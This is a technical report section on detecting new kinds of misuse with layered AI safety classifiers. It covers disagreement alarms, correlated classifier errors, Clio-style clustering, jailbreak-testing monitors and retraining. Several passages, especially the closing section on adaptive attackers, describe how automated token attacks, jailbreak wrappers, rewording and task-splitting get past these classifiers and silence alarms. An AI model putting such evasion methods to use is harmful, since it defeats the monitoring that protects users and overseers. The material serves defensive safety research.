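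Testing for disagreement between classifiers at the same level might be more useful after an incongruence alarm. A company could collect 50 incongruent messages and test whether they differ from known harms that its specific classifiers have missed. A difference would suggest that the 50 include something new. The comparison group has to be missed cases because incongruent messages are unusual and would probably differ from typical examples of known harms even if they included nothing new. Nobody appears to have tried this.

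### A test on four safety classifiers

The closest direct evidence on harm classifiers comes from Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The study used four classifiers, each of which returns a single score for how likely a prompt is to be unsafe:

- DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters that Leong fine-tuned on WildGuardMix, the collection from the LEG experiment;
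- Text-Moderation, which has the same encoder (the network that turns text into numbers) and the same fine-tuning data, but had earlier learned to sort text into nine moderation categories;
- Llama Guard 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters and unpublished training data;
- ShieldGemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, also with unpublished training data.

Leong attacked DeBERTa with an automated search that adds 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) to a harmful prompt and keeps changing them to lower the classifier's score. Of 100 attacked prompts, 49 ended below DeBERTa's threshold of 0.5. Two of these had started below it, so 47 attacks succeeded, but Leong used all 49 prompts as the test set.

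The disagreement score was the absolute difference between DeBERTa's score and another classifier's. Leong set the alarm threshold for each pair at the 95th percentile of the differences on clean inputs, so about 5% of clean inputs would raise an alarm. If ordinary traffic behaved the same way, a million messages would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

| Compared with DeBERTa | Prompts flagged | Share |
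|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 37 of 49 | 75.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 46 of 49 | 93.9% |
| Text-Moderation and Llama Guard 3, either one alarming | 48 of 49 | 98.0% |
| All three, any one alarming | 48 of 49 | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, with random tokens in place of the attack | 6 of 49 | 12.2% |

DeBERTa's scores alone gave little warning of the attacks. In a separate test with 22 successful attacks, Leong ran a monitor that looks for changes in the distribution of one classifier's scores. When applied to DeBERTa, the monitor missed the attacks in 38 of 40 runs because most of the attacked prompts scored like harmless ones.

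### General-purpose models as the second classifier

Leong also compared DeBERTa with general-purpose language models, using a different alarm rule. The system raised an alarm if the language model scored the prompt at 0.5 or more and DeBERTa scored it below 0.5. The size of the gap did not matter, so scores of 0.51 from the language model and 0.49 from DeBERTa would raise an alarm. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those in the table.

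GPT-4o-mini caught 41 of the 49 prompts (83.7%) and wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. GPT-5.1 caught 46 (93.9%) and wrongly flagged 6. At the prices in the study, a million calls would cost about $33 with GPT-4o-mini and $300 with GPT-5.1. Across 19 models, the detection rate ranged from 49% to 96%.

The added tokens barely changed these models' average scores, which suggests that the models were responding to the request itself. But the tokens could still make a model miss a particular prompt. In 59 of 980 combinations of prompt and model, the score fell from at least 0.5 to below 0.5 when Leong added them. Translation was a bigger problem, since GPT-4o-mini caught only 63.3% of the prompts in Spanish.

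A technical failure can also look like disagreement. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens of output, they used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned no score for any of 100 prompts. In an earlier test, Leong's software had recorded such empty answers as 1.0, so several models appeared to rate everything as dangerous. As with the missing verdicts in Young's tests, a detector should record empty answers separately.

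### Limits of the result

In this study, a large gap between peer classifiers showed that an attack had fooled DeBERTa in particular, and was not a general sign of novelty. Random tokens are unusual input for any classifier, but adding them to the same prompts raised an alarm in only 12.2% of cases. When Leong compared all six pairs of classifiers, the attacks produced significantly more disagreement than random tokens only in the three pairs that included DeBERTa. The control does not test whether the classifiers would disagree about a new harm in plain language, because it only added random tokens to familiar prompts.

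Disagreement nearly disappears when both models recognise the harm. Leong tested this on a different pair, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, with 30 plain harmful prompts and 20 that carried tokens designed to fool DeBERTa. The models gave these prompts average scores of 0.81 and 0.78, and their disagreement raised an alarm for only 1 of the 50. This is a serious limitation for finding new misuse, because a new harm that both models recognise, such as the pet registry letter, is not flagged as new. It does not matter for blocking, since either model alone would have caught most of the prompts.

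Leong found no clear benefit from combining classifiers with different architectures. The largest average gap, 0.899, was between DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which share an architecture. Whether a pair came from the same family explained about 1% of the variation in disagreement (p = 0.070). However, six pairs made from four models are too few to rule out a benefit. Leong did not identify why Text-Moderation did so well. The attack may have exploited details of DeBERTa's trained weights that Text-Moderation did not share. Llama Guard's scores on harmless prompts also varied about twice as much as Text-Moderation's, which may have raised Llama Guard's alarm threshold and made it less sensitive.

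The study is a preprint by a single author, and nobody appears to have replicated it. The main result is based on 49 prompts, one type of attack and one attacked classifier. The 95% confidence interval for Llama Guard's detection rate is 62% to 85%. The current version lists 19 corrections to the previous one and withdraws several secondary results, although Leong reports that the main findings on disagreement did not change direction. The attacks were not designed to evade the other classifiers, and attackers who can optimise against both classifiers in a pair do better.

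### When classifiers miss the same things

Peer disagreement can reveal a miss only if the other classifier gets the item right. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the standard formula for how often two safeguards fail together on the same input. If two classifiers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of all harmful messages, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

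Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. The table applies the formula to two classifiers that each miss 10%.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Exactly one misses | Share of misused messages missed by at least one that disagreement can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 1.8% | 17% |

As the correlation rises, the classifiers disagree less and more often miss the same cases. A company that looked only at disagreement might conclude from the last row that its classifiers were very reliable, although they are exactly as accurate as in the first row.

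Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors.

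More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A company that pairs the two best general classifiers it can buy may therefore get fewer useful disagreements than it expects.

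These measurements don't transfer directly to harm detection. Two classifiers that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same message. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure. Among cases in which at least one model is wrong, it calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For the misses in the table above, the shares are 5%, 38% and 83%.

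*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to harm detection because its models gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, even though different companies developed the models. The study suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures as possible causes. Some of the answers may also have been in the training data, which could have affected the correlations.

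Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards, including a guard model and two classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got past each. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice on a model without safeguards, and the results of the two runs correlated at 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that baseline, so they could not show that different types of safeguard fail on different requests. Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered whichever safeguard was used. However, the attack generated a new prompt for each safeguard, so the experiment compared which requests were vulnerable and did not test whether two safeguards miss the same text.

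Leong also concludes that the classifiers' detections were positively associated, because adding classifiers helped less than it would have if their misses were unrelated. But Leong's calculation assumes that every classifier is as good as Text-Moderation. Text-Moderation missed 3 of the 49 prompts and Llama Guard missed 12. If those misses were unrelated, an average of about 0.7 prompts would be missed by both classifiers. One was, so the result for this pair is consistent with unrelated misses.

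A company can test whether two classifiers complement each other by running both on labelled misuse from outside their training data and counting the cases that both miss. It cannot infer this from their names or architectures. Even after this test, agreement that a message is harmless is weak evidence against new kinds of misuse, because a gap in widely used training data can affect every classifier the company tests.

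### Alarm rules for several classifiers

With more than two classifiers, a company has to decide how many must raise an alarm before a reviewer sees the message. The most sensitive rule sends a message to review if any one classifier raises an alarm. If the classifiers' false alarms are independent, the noisy-or formula gives the combined false-positive rate, using each classifier's false-positive rate in place of its score. For two classifiers with rates of 5%, that is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 9.8%. The table shows how the combined rate grows as the company adds classifiers with the same rate.

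| Number of classifiers | Combined rate if independent | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 15% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 50% |

The combined false-alarm rate stays at 5% only if all the classifiers wrongly flag the same messages. In Leong's test, the third comparison caught no further attacks but could have raised the false-alarm rate by up to 5 percentage points.

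To keep the total false-positive rate at 5%, the company can divide it among the classifiers. Two classifiers would get 2.5% each, which requires higher thresholds and may cause more misses. Leong did not adjust the thresholds this way, so the pair would have caught at most 98.0% at a combined rate of 5%. Leong also picked the best pair using the same 49 prompts, which favours the result.

Adding up results from separate tests can be misleading if one safeguard changes the next one's input. From tests of single safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted that their full set would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Some of their safeguards alter the prompt or add instructions to it, whereas a classifier can leave it unchanged. A company that runs its classifiers side by side on the original text avoids this problem, but it should still measure the combined false-positive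 rate directly.

Requiring every classifier to alarm reduces false positives but misses more attacks. Two comparisons with false-positive rates of 5% would have a combined rate of 0.25% if their false alarms were independent, and never more than 5%. Leong's totals imply that Text-Moderation and Llama Guard both flagged 35 of the 49 attacked prompts, so this rule would have caught 71% of them, compared with 98% if an alarm from either classifier were enough.

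A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single classifier. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but without the answer key nobody could have known which one to trust. Classifiers that miss a new form of misuse may likewise outvote the one that recognises it. A company can block messages by majority vote and still save those that only one classifier flagged. It can then start its review with the messages flagged by the classifier that has the fewest false alarms.

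## From a flagged conversation to a confirmed new pattern

Each incongruence alarm concerns one message, so a reviewer needs to see related alarms together to recognise a recurring pattern of misuse. In the earlier example, 40 of the 1,040 incongruent messages were new misuse. Suppose all 40 are pet registry letters. The company has to find them among the other alarms, decide what they are, name them, train a classifier to recognise them and check that they no longer raise the alarm.

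### Collecting alarms and removing duplicates

For each alarm, the company should save the text, the general score, every specific score before any correction, and the version of each classifier. Without the versions, nobody can tell later whether a score changed because the traffic changed or because someone retrained a classifier.

Users often send the same request several times or copy prompts from each other. A reviewer needs to read only one copy, but the company should record how many copies there were and how many accounts sent them, because repetition can be evidence of misuse. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that Anthropic found with a tool of the same name, which groups Claude conversations by content. In one large group of conversations, many accounts had used the same complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic investigated the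 accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them, although it does not usually close an account over a single violation of that kind.

### Grouping similar conversations

Clio first has a language model answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the conversations into a chosen number of groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, then repeats the last two steps. Finally, a language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary for it.

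The question the model answers about each flagged conversation determines how the conversations are grouped. If the model describes what the user wants, the pet registry letters may be grouped with other demands for fake fees. If it describes how the user words the request, role-plays may be grouped together whatever their aim. A company looking for both new harms and new techniques could group the same flagged conversations twice, once by each question.

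In a test on 19,476 machine-written conversations with known topics, Clio matched 94% to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Finding rare misuse is harder than matching conversations to broad topics. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the grouping may work poorly for rare topics and that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. K-means puts every conversation into some group, so an isolated letter would end up among conversations it barely resembles. Forty letters could plausibly form their own group, but two probably would not. Reviewers should therefore also read some of the alarms far from the centre of their group.

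Grouping can also reveal misuse that never raises an incongruence alarm. Using Clio, Anthropic found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, as part of a coordinated spam operation. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a general classifier reading them one at a time would have correctly labeled each one harmless. To find cases like this, a company has to group some of its ordinary traffic as well as the conversations that raise alarms.

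This kind of search intrudes on users' privacy. In ordinary use, Clio discards groups that come from only a few accounts. Anthropic drops that rule for safety investigations and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results back to accounts.

### Comparing verdicts group by group

Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Anthropic then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the ratings accounted for about half of the variation in flag rates between groups (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Some groups on which the two methods disagreed appear below.

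| Group | Model's rating | Safety classifiers | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on CVs and job applications | Low | Often flagged | False positive |
| Programming questions related to security | Low | Often flagged | False positive |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | Low | Often flagged | False positive |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | High | Often missed | False negative |
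| Novels with extreme sexual and violent content | High | Flagged 60% | False negative |
| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | High | Flagged 31% | False negative |

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers flagged CVs because CVs contain personal details, which are also common in the kinds of people-tracking that Anthropic bans.

This comparison is similar to a search for incongruence, but it uses the model's rating as the general score and compares groups instead of single messages. However, none of the missed groups in the table is clearly a new harm, and Anthropic's policy already banned sexually explicit content. The results show that comparing verdicts by group can find gaps in existing classifiers, but not that it finds new kinds of misuse. Anthropic's search for unknown harms before the 2024 US elections had a similar outcome. Most of the election-related activity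 it removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already prohibited.

The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so a mistake by the model would look like a mistake by the classifiers. Some conversations in the group may have been harmless, so a flag rate of 31% does not mean that the classifiers missed 69% of the harm. Because the model and the classifiers date from 2024, the rates are weak evidence of how Anthropic's current system performs.

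### Judging a group

Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone. A person should read sample conversations as well as the summary, because a summary can be too broad or describe only some of the group. The reviewer can then reach one of five verdicts on an incongruent group.

| Verdict | What the reviewer finds | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| New harm | A harmful aim outside every category | Adds a category and trains a classifier for it |
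| New technique | A known aim in an unfamiliar form | Adds examples to the existing classifier and records the technique |
| Known harm that its classifier missed | A known aim in a familiar form | Corrects the classifier |
| False alarm by the general classifier | A harmless aim | Adds harmless examples to the general classifier's training |
| Gap in the policy | A clear aim that the rules neither allow nor forbid | Decides on a rule, then judges the group again |

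Rewriting a few of the requests in plain words helps separate these cases. Suppose a group consists of odd stories in which a character dictates an email from a bank. If the password classifier does not flag the stories but flags a plain request for the same email, the form of the request probably caused the miss. If the classifier does not flag the plain request either, the reviewer should compare it with the written definition of the category. A request that fits the definition is a known harm that the classifier missed, while a harmful request that fits no category's definition is a new harm.

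Sometimes a reviewer can't tell whether a conversation is harmful. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's collection of 34,248 examples for training guard models, let annotators choose "Needs Caution" when there was too little context to decide. It was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 examples that people labelled, or about 13%. A company should separate such cases from gaps in its policy, because a new rule will not help a reviewer who doesn't know what the user was trying to do.

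Reviewers will also disagree with each other. The annotators of AEGIS2.0 agreed about 74% of the time, despite detailed guidelines and regular training. Two people should therefore judge each group independently before the company creates a category from it.

### Testing a suspected jailbreak by its effect

If a reviewer suspects a new technique, the company can test whether it works for other harmful requests. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, automated such a test. Their monitor looks for universal jailbreaks, which are wrappers that work with almost any harmful request. It has three steps:

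1. OpenAI's Moderation API checks the main model's response. If the response is not harmful, the test ends.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the wrapper from the harmful request inside it. It did this correctly in 95% of cases.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the wrapper, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to Mistral 7B, a small language model. If the responses contain at least five types of harm, the monitor labels the wrapper a jailbreak.

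Counting types of harm rather than harmful responses prevents a common mistake. When a prompt is long or made for a single purpose, the model may answer the original request instead of the new one. All ten responses are then harmful in the same way, so they count as one type.

The monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful response, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 81.5% of all attempts, including failed ones. Some false positives came from harmless prompts with words such as "wound" or "abuse". Others came from harmful requests that Mistral answered without a jailbreak.

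The monitor's main advantage is on unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues compared it with a detector they had trained on known jailbreaks. They tested both on two automated attacks absent from the training data. Both attacks generate text to add to a harmful request. The table shows the share each method caught among prompts that produced a harmful response.

| Attack | Caught by the monitor | Caught by the trained detector |
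|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

The monitor would not help with the pet registry letter, which has no wrapper to test. It also depends on the Moderation API, so it would miss any new harm that the API does not recognise at the first step. A jailbreak that works for only one kind of request would also fail the test, although it could still be a new technique. The monitor therefore supports one of the five verdicts, and a negative result does not rule that verdict out.

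### Checking whether the pattern is already known

A technique that is new to one company may already have a name elsewhere. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks examined how researchers name attacks on language models. They had a language model extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers and mark whether the paper claimed it as new. Merging different names for the same attack reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 attacks. One attack, GCG, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers.

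The researchers then looked for conflicting or suspicious claims of novelty and reviewed 76 of them by hand. They corrected 33, which changed the count for 42 mentions. It would be wrong to conclude that researchers had rediscovered an old attack 42 times, because the 33 corrections had several causes:

| Cause of the false claim | Number |
|---|---|
| A general category marked as a new attack | 15 |
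| The same attack extracted twice from one paper | 9 |
| A rediscovery that did not credit the original | 5 |
| Different attacks with the same name | 4 |

Only five were rediscoveries. At least 24 were record-keeping errors, many of them probably made by the language model that read the papers. But the checks could catch a false claim only if another paper contradicted it, so the true number of rediscoveries may be much higher than five. For this reason, Iyer and colleagues treat their count of 1,133 new attacks as an upper limit.

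A company that keeps its own list of patterns will probably make the same record-keeping errors. It should compare a new group with the descriptions of earlier ones, since a search by name will miss most matches. In the audit, only 2.1% of the attacks had exactly the same name as an existing entry, and another 2.7% had a similarly spelled name. A language model sorted the remaining 95.2% by meaning. People checked 200 of those decisions and judged 92% correct.

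Whether a conversation counts as new also depends on how finely the list divides attacks. Two experts independently sorted 115 attacks. They chose the same narrow entry, out of 507, for 70% of the attacks and the same broad class, out of 24, for 86%. Most disagreements arose because one expert accepted a broad entry and the other wanted a more precise one. If the company's list has an entry for "fake official letters", a reviewer may file the pet registry letter there and never report it as new.

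### Naming a pattern and adding a category

AEGIS2.0 had human annotators record a form of incongruence. If a conversation was unsafe but fitted none of the 12 main categories, the annotator chose "Other" and then either picked from some suggested extra categories or described the harm in a free-text note.

Ghosh and colleagues sorted these answers into nine further categories: illegal activity, immoral or unethical content, unauthorised advice, political misinformation and conspiracy, fraud and deception, copyright and plagiarism, high-risk government decisions, malware, and manipulation. They describe all nine as sparse. Fraud and malware were already known in 2025, and the annotators had seen suggestions, so the result is better evidence that answers under "Other" can help find categories missing from a list than that they can help find previously unknown harms. Finding missing categories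 is still useful to a company whose list is incomplete.

The researchers also tested whether naming the extra categories helped a guard model tell safe content from unsafe content. They trained one version with the 12 main categories and "Other", and another with the nine extra categories added. The table gives the average F1 over four tests.

| Training data | 12 categories and "Other" | Nine more categories |
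|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 without added refusals | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| AEGIS2.0 with 5,200 added refusals | 81.3 | 80.8 |

The longer list raised the score by almost six points on one test but lowered it by three on another, and it stopped helping once the researchers added examples of models refusing harmful requests. A new category is therefore unlikely to improve the general verdict much. It would mainly help the company count the new harm separately and choose a response to it.

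The definition of the new category should state what it excludes. "Letters about pet registration" would cover genuine reminders from a local council. "Demands for payment to an invented authority" describes the deception, but would also cover a fake parking fine. The company may want that, but the wider the definition, the more varied the examples the classifier will need.

### Choosing which examples to label

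Reviewers usually begin with the items with the highest disagreement scores. This is a reasonable way to find a new pattern, but it may be a poor way to choose examples for training a classifier. Sasli and Coughlin (2026), in *Anomaly-ranked confirmation slows new-class learning*, studied this problem using glitches in the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, heart recordings and photographs.

Researchers removed one class at a time from a classifier's training data and used an anomaly detector to rank that class's items by how unfamiliar they looked. They then gave the classifier some of these items as examples of a new class and measured how many other members of the class it recognised at a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier recognised fewer when given the highest-ranked items than when given the same number of random ones.

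| Data | Classes on which ten top-ranked examples did worse than ten random ones | Top-ranked examples needed to match ten random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Detector glitches | 20 of 22 | About 18 |
| Heart recordings | 10 of 11 | About 19 |
| Photographs | 13 of 13 | More than 20 |

The likely reason is that the most unfamiliar items are also the easiest to learn. After a single random example of a new type of glitch, the classifier recognised 69% of the members that the anomaly detector had flagged, but only 24% of the others. More examples from the top of the ranking therefore do little to help the classifier recognise the harder members.

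A company cannot draw random examples from a class that nobody has identified yet. Sasli and Coughlin therefore also ran a more realistic test, in which the new class was mixed with known classes and a second new one. A reviewer could check 20 items, and items from the other classes counted toward that limit.

| How the reviewer chose 20 items | Glitches: members found | Glitches: recognised afterwards | Photographs: members found | Photographs: recognised afterwards |
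|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 15.6 | 57% | 10.8 | 70% |
| Random choice among alarms | 12.9 | 66% | 7.2 | 72% |
| Highest-ranked at first, then random choice among the new classifier's alarms | not given | 68% | not given | 77% |

The highest-ranked items included more members of the new class but produced a worse classifier. The best method used the ranking only until the reviewer confirmed at least two members. The researchers then trained a first version of the new classifier and drew the remaining items at random from those it flagged. In a separate experiment without other classes mixed in, a similar change recovered 63% of the loss for glitches and 72% for photographs but did not help with heart recordings.

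This suggests that reviewers should work from the top of a queue of incongruent messages until a pattern appears, then sample more widely. The highest-scoring pet registry letters may be the crudest, with open threats to seize the dog. If reviewers label only those, the new classifier may miss a polite reminder that asks for the same fee. They should also label letters from lower in the queue and run an early version of the classifier on traffic that raised no alarm. This may find some of the 10 letters that the general classifier missed, which are not in the queue.

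New classes were also harder to learn when the known classes resembled them. For glitches, recognising 80% of a new class took a median of 4.3 examples when the three nearest known classes were present and 1.6 when three distant ones replaced them. A new scam that resembles known scams may therefore need more examples than you would expect from its small size.

These results apply to language models only by analogy. Sasli and Coughlin ranked items by how poorly they fitted the known classes, rather than by disagreement between a general and a specific classifier. Their labels came from existing datasets and did not include the mistakes reviewers make with borderline messages. They also note that hiding a known class differs from meeting a truly new one.

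### Retraining the classifiers

A new specific classifier will need updating as users change how they word their requests. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then retrained the detector every week. In one version, it used the true label of every prompt from the past week. In another, it used its own predictions as labels, so nobody had to label anything after the first month.

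| Method | Jailbreaks caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on true labels | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. About 3,000 of them came from 76 templates, which the researchers sampled according to their popularity on a website. One week's jailbreaks therefore often resembled the last week's. The method did worse when it started with only one week of labelled data. It caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% with true labels.

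Retraining the detector only on the half of the data it was least certain about also did worse. It then caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly less than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. As with the anomaly rankings, the most unusual examples were not enough by themselves.

Automatic labels are riskier for a new harm. The specific classifiers have already rejected the pet registry letters, so they would label them harmless in the next training set. Each round of retraining could then make the letters harder to detect. A company should keep incongruent messages out of automatically labelled data until a person has judged them.

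The monitor that tests jailbreaks by their effect can correct some of these errors. Of the jailbreaks that the weekly detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful response, and the monitor could catch 75% of those, or about 43% of all the misses. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could add such cases to the detector's training data.

### Checking that the disagreement disappears

The last step is to run all the classifiers on pet registry letters that the company kept out of training. Before the company added the new classifier, the gap between the general score of 0.92 and the highest specific score was 0.87. If the new classifier gives a letter 0.90, the gap falls to 0.02 and the letter counts as a known harm. The general score should stay about the same. If the gap closes because that score fell, the company has made its general classifier worse.

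The total number of alarms is a poor measure of success. If the new classifier recognises 36 of the 40 letters that used to raise an alarm, alarms per million messages fall only from 1,040 to 1,004, because nearly all the others were false. A fall to 600 would be a bad sign, because it would mean that the new classifier was also mistaking hundreds of harmless messages for the fraud, and it could hide other new harms by misclassifying them too. The company should therefore test it on similar but harmless texts, such as real licence reminders, and on unrelated frauds.

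If the verdict is a false alarm by the general classifier, that classifier should then give similar harmless messages lower scores. If the verdict is a new technique, the existing classifier for that harm should score the disguised requests higher than before and still give plain ones high scores.

The check can confirm that the training worked even when the reviewer's verdict was wrong. If a reviewer labelled 40 genuine licence reminders as fraud, a classifier trained on them would flag similar reminders, and the disagreement would still disappear. A second reviewer should therefore judge a sample of the messages that the new classifier flags, without seeing its score or the first reviewer's verdict.

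## Attackers who know about the detector

The users in the pet registry example did nothing to avoid the detector. An adaptive attacker knows or infers how a detector works and adjusts to it. Such an attacker can avoid an incongruence alarm without fooling every classifier, because the alarm requires a high general score and low specific scores on the same message. Lowering the general score or raising a specific score is enough to prevent it.

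### Three ways to silence the alarm

The made-up scores below are for the pet registry letter before and after three kinds of evasion. The detector raises an alarm when the gap is at least 0.5.

| Case | General score | Highest specific score | Gap | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original letter | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.87 | Raises an alarm |
| The general classifier rejects it too | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Treats it as harmless |
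| A specific classifier accepts it | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 | Treats it as a known harm |
| The user splits the task into several requests | 0.10 or less | 0.05 or less | 0.10 or less | Treats each request as harmless |

For a new harm, the specific scores are already low, so an attacker has to fool only the general classifier to avoid detection. In Leong's study of peer disagreement, an automated search fooled DeBERTa, the classifier it targeted, on 47 of 100 prompts. Ready-made jailbreak templates worked about 1% of the time, which Leong attributes to similar examples in DeBERTa's training data. Rewording the request in ordinary language worked on 1 prompt in 30, and GPT-4o-mini still gave that prompt the highest possible score. The last two rates may not hold for other prompts. Young's new prompts, many of which presented a harmful aim as business or research, got past even the strongest guards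 at least half the time.

An attacker can also try to make a specific classifier accept the message. One acceptance is enough to prevent an alert, so every classifier the company adds gives the attacker another chance. The benefit to the attacker depends on how the company treats that category. The attacker gains little if a "fake shop" label leads to an account review, but if the label only adds a warning to the answer, the attacker gets the letter and no reviewer looks for a new pattern. Nobody appears to have measured how often attackers can fool a text detector this way.

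The company can make this evasion less useful by basing its response on the general score as well as the category. A message with a very high general score would then never get the mildest treatment just because of its category. Reviewers can also sample messages from mildly treated categories. The sample should include messages the specific classifier accepted with high confidence, because an attacker may aim well above the threshold.

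### Splitting a task across requests

Suppose the pet registry user asks for a logo in one conversation, a polite reminder about an unpaid fee in another, and the text of a payment page in a third. The general classifier scores the requests 0.06, 0.10 and 0.08. These low scores are reasonable, since honest businesses need the same things. Combining the scores with noisy-or doesn't help much, because the result is only 0.22.

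A general classifier given all three requests together might detect the fraud and score them 0.85, while the specific classifiers still give 0.05. The set is then incongruent, although no single request is. A company can find such cases only by comparing general and specific scores for a user's requests as a group.

In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how well classifiers detect tasks split across several requests. They built a benchmark for stateful defences, which use a record of a user's earlier requests. From 4,800 machine-written candidates, they kept 50 biology questions that weaker models usually got wrong and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to answer. They tested whether a classifier could distinguish requests based on these questions from requests based on related questions that models answer freely.

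The table shows how often Llama Guard 3 scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Jailbreaks | Split requests |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 71% | 60% |
| After further training on examples of the attack | 89% | 76% |

Training helped, but split requests remained harder to detect than jailbreaks. The test was demanding because the harmless requests covered the same subject as the harmful ones. A classifier might do better at distinguishing split requests from everyday traffic.

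Brown and colleagues then saved each user's earlier requests with the highest harm scores and showed them to the classifier along with the new one. This raised the result for the further-trained Llama Guard only from 76% to 79%, but raised it from 71% to 86% for Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. The larger model was apparently better at identifying what the requests had in common.

This method can miss tasks whose parts look ordinary. It selects earlier requests by their individual scores, so it might never select the request for a logo. A company could also include requests about the same project, whatever their scores.

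Harmless requests from the same account also make detection harder. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of the parts of a split task and 5% of harmless requests. If an account sends only 10 parts of a split task, the classifier flags six requests, all correctly. If the account also sends 390 harmless requests, the classifier wrongly flags about 20 of them, for a total of about 26 flags. Brown and colleagues found that a large share of harmless requests greatly reduced the precision of every classifier they tested, even with the record of earlier requests.

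*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studied split tasks within a single conversation. Its benchmark has about 6,200 machine-written transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. Some contain a harmful task split into 3 to 13 requests, with a median of seven. Monitors that judged the agent's actions gave these transcripts higher scores than harmless ones about 95% of the time. This result isn't comparable with those of Brown and colleagues, who used different transcripts and harmless examples.

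The monitors were much worse at identifying when the harm began. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor's first flag as timely only if it came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the agent completed the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and completes the theft at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would be too late to prevent the harm. All 17 monitor configurations were poor at locating the harm in split tasks.

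Late flags matter less in an offline search for new misuse, since they can still lead a reviewer to the pattern. False alarms matter more. When Pramod and colleagues measured detection at a fixed threshold, they allowed a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which would be far too high for a search through ordinary traffic.

### Four levels of attacker knowledge

Leong measured how well a second classifier protects the first against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The table gives the main results.

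| What the attacker knows | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a second classifier | At least one of two second classifiers flagged 48 of 49 attacked prompts |
| A second classifier exists, but the attacker has no access to it | The best single second classifier flagged 46 of 49 |
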